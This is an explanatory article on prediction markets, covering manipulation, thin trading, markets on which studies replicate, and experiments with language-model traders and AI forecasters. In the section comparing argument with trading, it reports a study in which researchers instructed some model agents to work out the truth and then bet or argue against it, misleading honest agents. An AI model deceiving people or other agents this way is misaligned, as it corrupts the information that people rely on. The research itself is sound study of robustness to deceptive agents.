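| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.31 | $6.07 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.08 | $8.23 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | $91.63 | $5.41 |

The trader does best by moving the price to exactly 0.70, because below that price each extra share costs less than the trader thinks it is worth, and above it each costs more.

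### Manipulation, thin trading and long shots

Some people want the price to be wrong, such as a campaign that hopes to make its candidate look like the favorite. Hanson argued that these manipulators can make a market more accurate, because the money they lose rewards those who trade against them. Suppose an analyst could establish that an event's probability is 0.70, but the research would cost $15. If the price is 0.50, the expected profit from moving it to 0.70 is only $8.23, so the research isn't worthwhile. If a manipulator pushes the price down to 0.40, the expected profit rises to $18.38, which more than covers the cost.

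Prediction markets correct a wrong price only if someone notices it and has the money to trade against it. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites an experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices at random in 817 prediction markets and could still see the effect 60 days later. The effect faded somewhat, and markets with more traders were harder to manipulate.

Thin trading is a problem even without manipulators. Hanson's rule lets anyone trade, but people who know the answer may still not take part. Galanis also cites a field study by Bossaerts and colleagues in which informed traders were a small minority, and markets with informed traders made better forecasts than those without.

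Bettors on horse races have long paid too much for long shots and too little for favorites, and prediction markets can have the same bias. The profit from correcting it may be too small to attract traders. If a Yes contract costs 3 cents when the event has a 1 percent chance of happening, a trader who buys No for 97 cents expects to gain 2 cents, a return of about 2 percent. A savings account may pay more if the market won't settle for a year.

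### Betting on which studies will replicate

Hanson first suggested markets on scientific studies in *Could gambling save science?*, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. Anna Dreber and colleagues published a test of the idea in 2015, using findings from that year's large psychology replication project. Colin Camerer and colleagues ran another in 2018 with social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

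*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two tests with two others. Before the results were public, researchers estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded contracts on whether it would. In the table, a final price or average survey estimate of at least 0.50 counts as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
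|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2, 2018 | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 |

The markets were right about 73 percent of the findings and the surveys about 66 percent. This accuracy is useful, but the markets' advantage comes to only seven findings out of 103, and a survey is simpler to run. In economics, predicting that every finding would replicate would have been as accurate as the market. Trading also did not remove the traders' shared over-optimism, as prices averaged 0.63 when about half of the findings replicated.

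A newer study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Forecasters expected 70 percent of 28 classic psychology findings to replicate, but 57 percent did. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey answers at 0.26, though both figures are imprecise because there were so few findings.

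Markets can also help scientists decide which studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The researchers repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. The random choice gave traders a reason to bet on every experiment, since any of them might be repeated. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

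Adding algorithms to such markets has had mixed results. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe markets from 2023 in which researchers traded alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replications. Fifteen studies were tested in markets with people alone, programs alone, and both together. The average gap between the final price and the outcome (1 or 0) was 0.44 with people alone, 0.45 with both, and 0.48 with programs alone. A constant price of 0.50 would have given a gap of 0.50. Some participants never traded, and each program started with $500 while each person had $25 per market.

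Newer systems may do better than these programs, which were not language models. In the first round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which began in 2025, no AI system beat the score for answering 50 percent every time, but nearly all did in the second round.

### Ten copies of one model

Hanson's rule rewards traders for honesty, but it can't supply information that none of them has. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested what happens when the traders are copies of one language model. Most of their markets used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The questions, which test common misconceptions, each had one right and one wrong answer. The market worked as follows:

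1. Each agent started with $100 and kept its gains and losses over 50 questions.
2. The agents took turns over three rounds, and each saw the current prices before choosing an answer and stating its confidence.
3. If its confidence was higher than the price of its answer, it bet a share of its money equal to the difference.
4. The market's answer was the one with the higher final price.

The agents' errors correlated at about 0.70, so ten of them carried as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 66 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent.

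Markets can do better when AI traders hold different evidence. In Galanis's experiment, three agents held private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. In the easiest version, the answer was Yes if at least two of three clues said Yes, and all three did. The first trader sees one Yes clue. There is a 3/4 probability that at least one of the other two clues also says Yes, so the trader moves the price to 0.75. The second trader infers from that price that the first clue was Yes. Its own clue is also Yes, which is enough to settle the question, so it moves the price to 1.

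Agents understood this version well, and the typical market across all versions priced the right answer at 0.91. But in the hardest version, where traders had to reason about what others knew about one another, the typical price was an uninformative 0.50. Some markets were also confidently wrong. The average squared error was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have produced. More capable models from spring 2026 did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest.

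### Preference training and shared errors

Begin and colleagues suspected that preference training made the copies err together. They compared the same models before and after direct preference optimization, a kind of preference training that uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Model size is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
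|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

This is better evidence of causation than comparing finished models, because the models in each pair differ mainly in one stage of training. The Princeton figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the earlier version did little better than guessing, and errors from independent guesses are unrelated.

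However, the comparison concerns copies of the same model, whose errors become more correlated whenever the model answers more consistently. If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right each time it answers any question, separate copies will make different mistakes, and a vote among many copies will almost always be right. If training makes the model always right on 60 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest, each copy is as accurate as before, but voting no longer helps. Preference training seems to have had this kind of effect. The experiment does not show that preference training makes models from different companies share more errors. Testing that would require comparing several companies' models before and after the training.

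Begin and colleagues also tried to make the traders more varied. Across four model families, errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of one model and at 0.40 between different models. Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy. Setting the copies to different levels of randomness lowered it about as much but seemed to reduce accuracy. Even with these changes, ten agents were equivalent to only about two independent forecasters.

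### Argument compared with trading

Begin and colleagues also had ten agents discuss their answers and give reasons for them, instead of trading. The researchers told some agents to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it.

| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Market right | Argument right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
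| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Arguments carry more information than prices. When most agents are honest, an agent that has made a mistake can correct it by reading why others disagree. But an honest agent among mostly dishonest ones reads many misleading arguments. In a market, it sees only a price, and dishonest traders who bet against the truth lose money, so they have less to bet with on later questions. It also costs more to push a price the further it is from even odds. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately, and only the difference with nine dishonest agents was clear.

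In another version, dishonest agents skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. With eight dishonest agents, accuracy rose from 55.2 to 77.2 percent. A program imposed this rule using the answer key, although Begin and colleagues describe the result as attackers deterring themselves. The rule also removed the dishonest agents mainly where they did harm. Where the honest agents were wrong, the dishonest ones often mistook the same wrong answer for the truth and bet against it, which helped the market.

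All the models in this study were small except the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. They could not look anything up, and they usually stated 90 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right. Real forecasting questions concern the future, and traders can search for new evidence.

### AI forecasters and human crowds

The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best individual human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots, competes with ten professional forecasters. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a plausible range of −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they scored −0.26 in the summer. Adding weaker bots did not help, as a team of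 all 274 scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with records of exceptional accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for newer questions. Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*, though it has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. A new round with human forecasters was due in fall 2026.

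Active markets are harder to beat than individuals or one-time surveys. Forecasters are often compared by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In *ForecastGym* (2026), market prices scored 0.176, the best AI model 0.217 and the average of four models 0.219. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a larger gap, with the models' average scoring about twice as high as a human market. It notes that an earlier study in which models matched a human crowd compared them with people who each gave one estimate. Traders, by contrast, keep revising a market price as they learn from news and one another.

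On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current price and could copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat that price.

### Combining people and AI

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a market's estimate if its errors are different enough. For two forecasters without a consistent bias, giving a little weight to the AI forecast helps only if:

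error correlation < √(market's Brier score ÷ AI's Brier score)

For the market and the four-model average in *ForecastGym*, the limit is √(0.176/0.219), or about 0.90. A blend with 20 percent weight on the models scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone, and an equal blend scored 0.189. These scores imply an error correlation of about 0.92, just above the limit.

A high correlation between the errors of people and models does not necessarily mean that they reason alike. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, their errors match perfectly, because neither could have known the result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' older models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation also reflects events that nobody could have foreseen.

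Other tests of combining forecasts had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on actively traded markets, combining its AI forecasts with the market price worked better than using either alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of predictions about new businesses, combining the best person with the best model did worse than using the model alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which help from an AI assistant made people's own forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was told to be overconfident.

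But if everyone consults the same assistant, the crowd may lose some of the independence that makes it worth combining with AI. Spiro looked for this loss in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what language models would later predict, but the crowd's general movement toward the truth could explain this shift. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones after January 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on AI.
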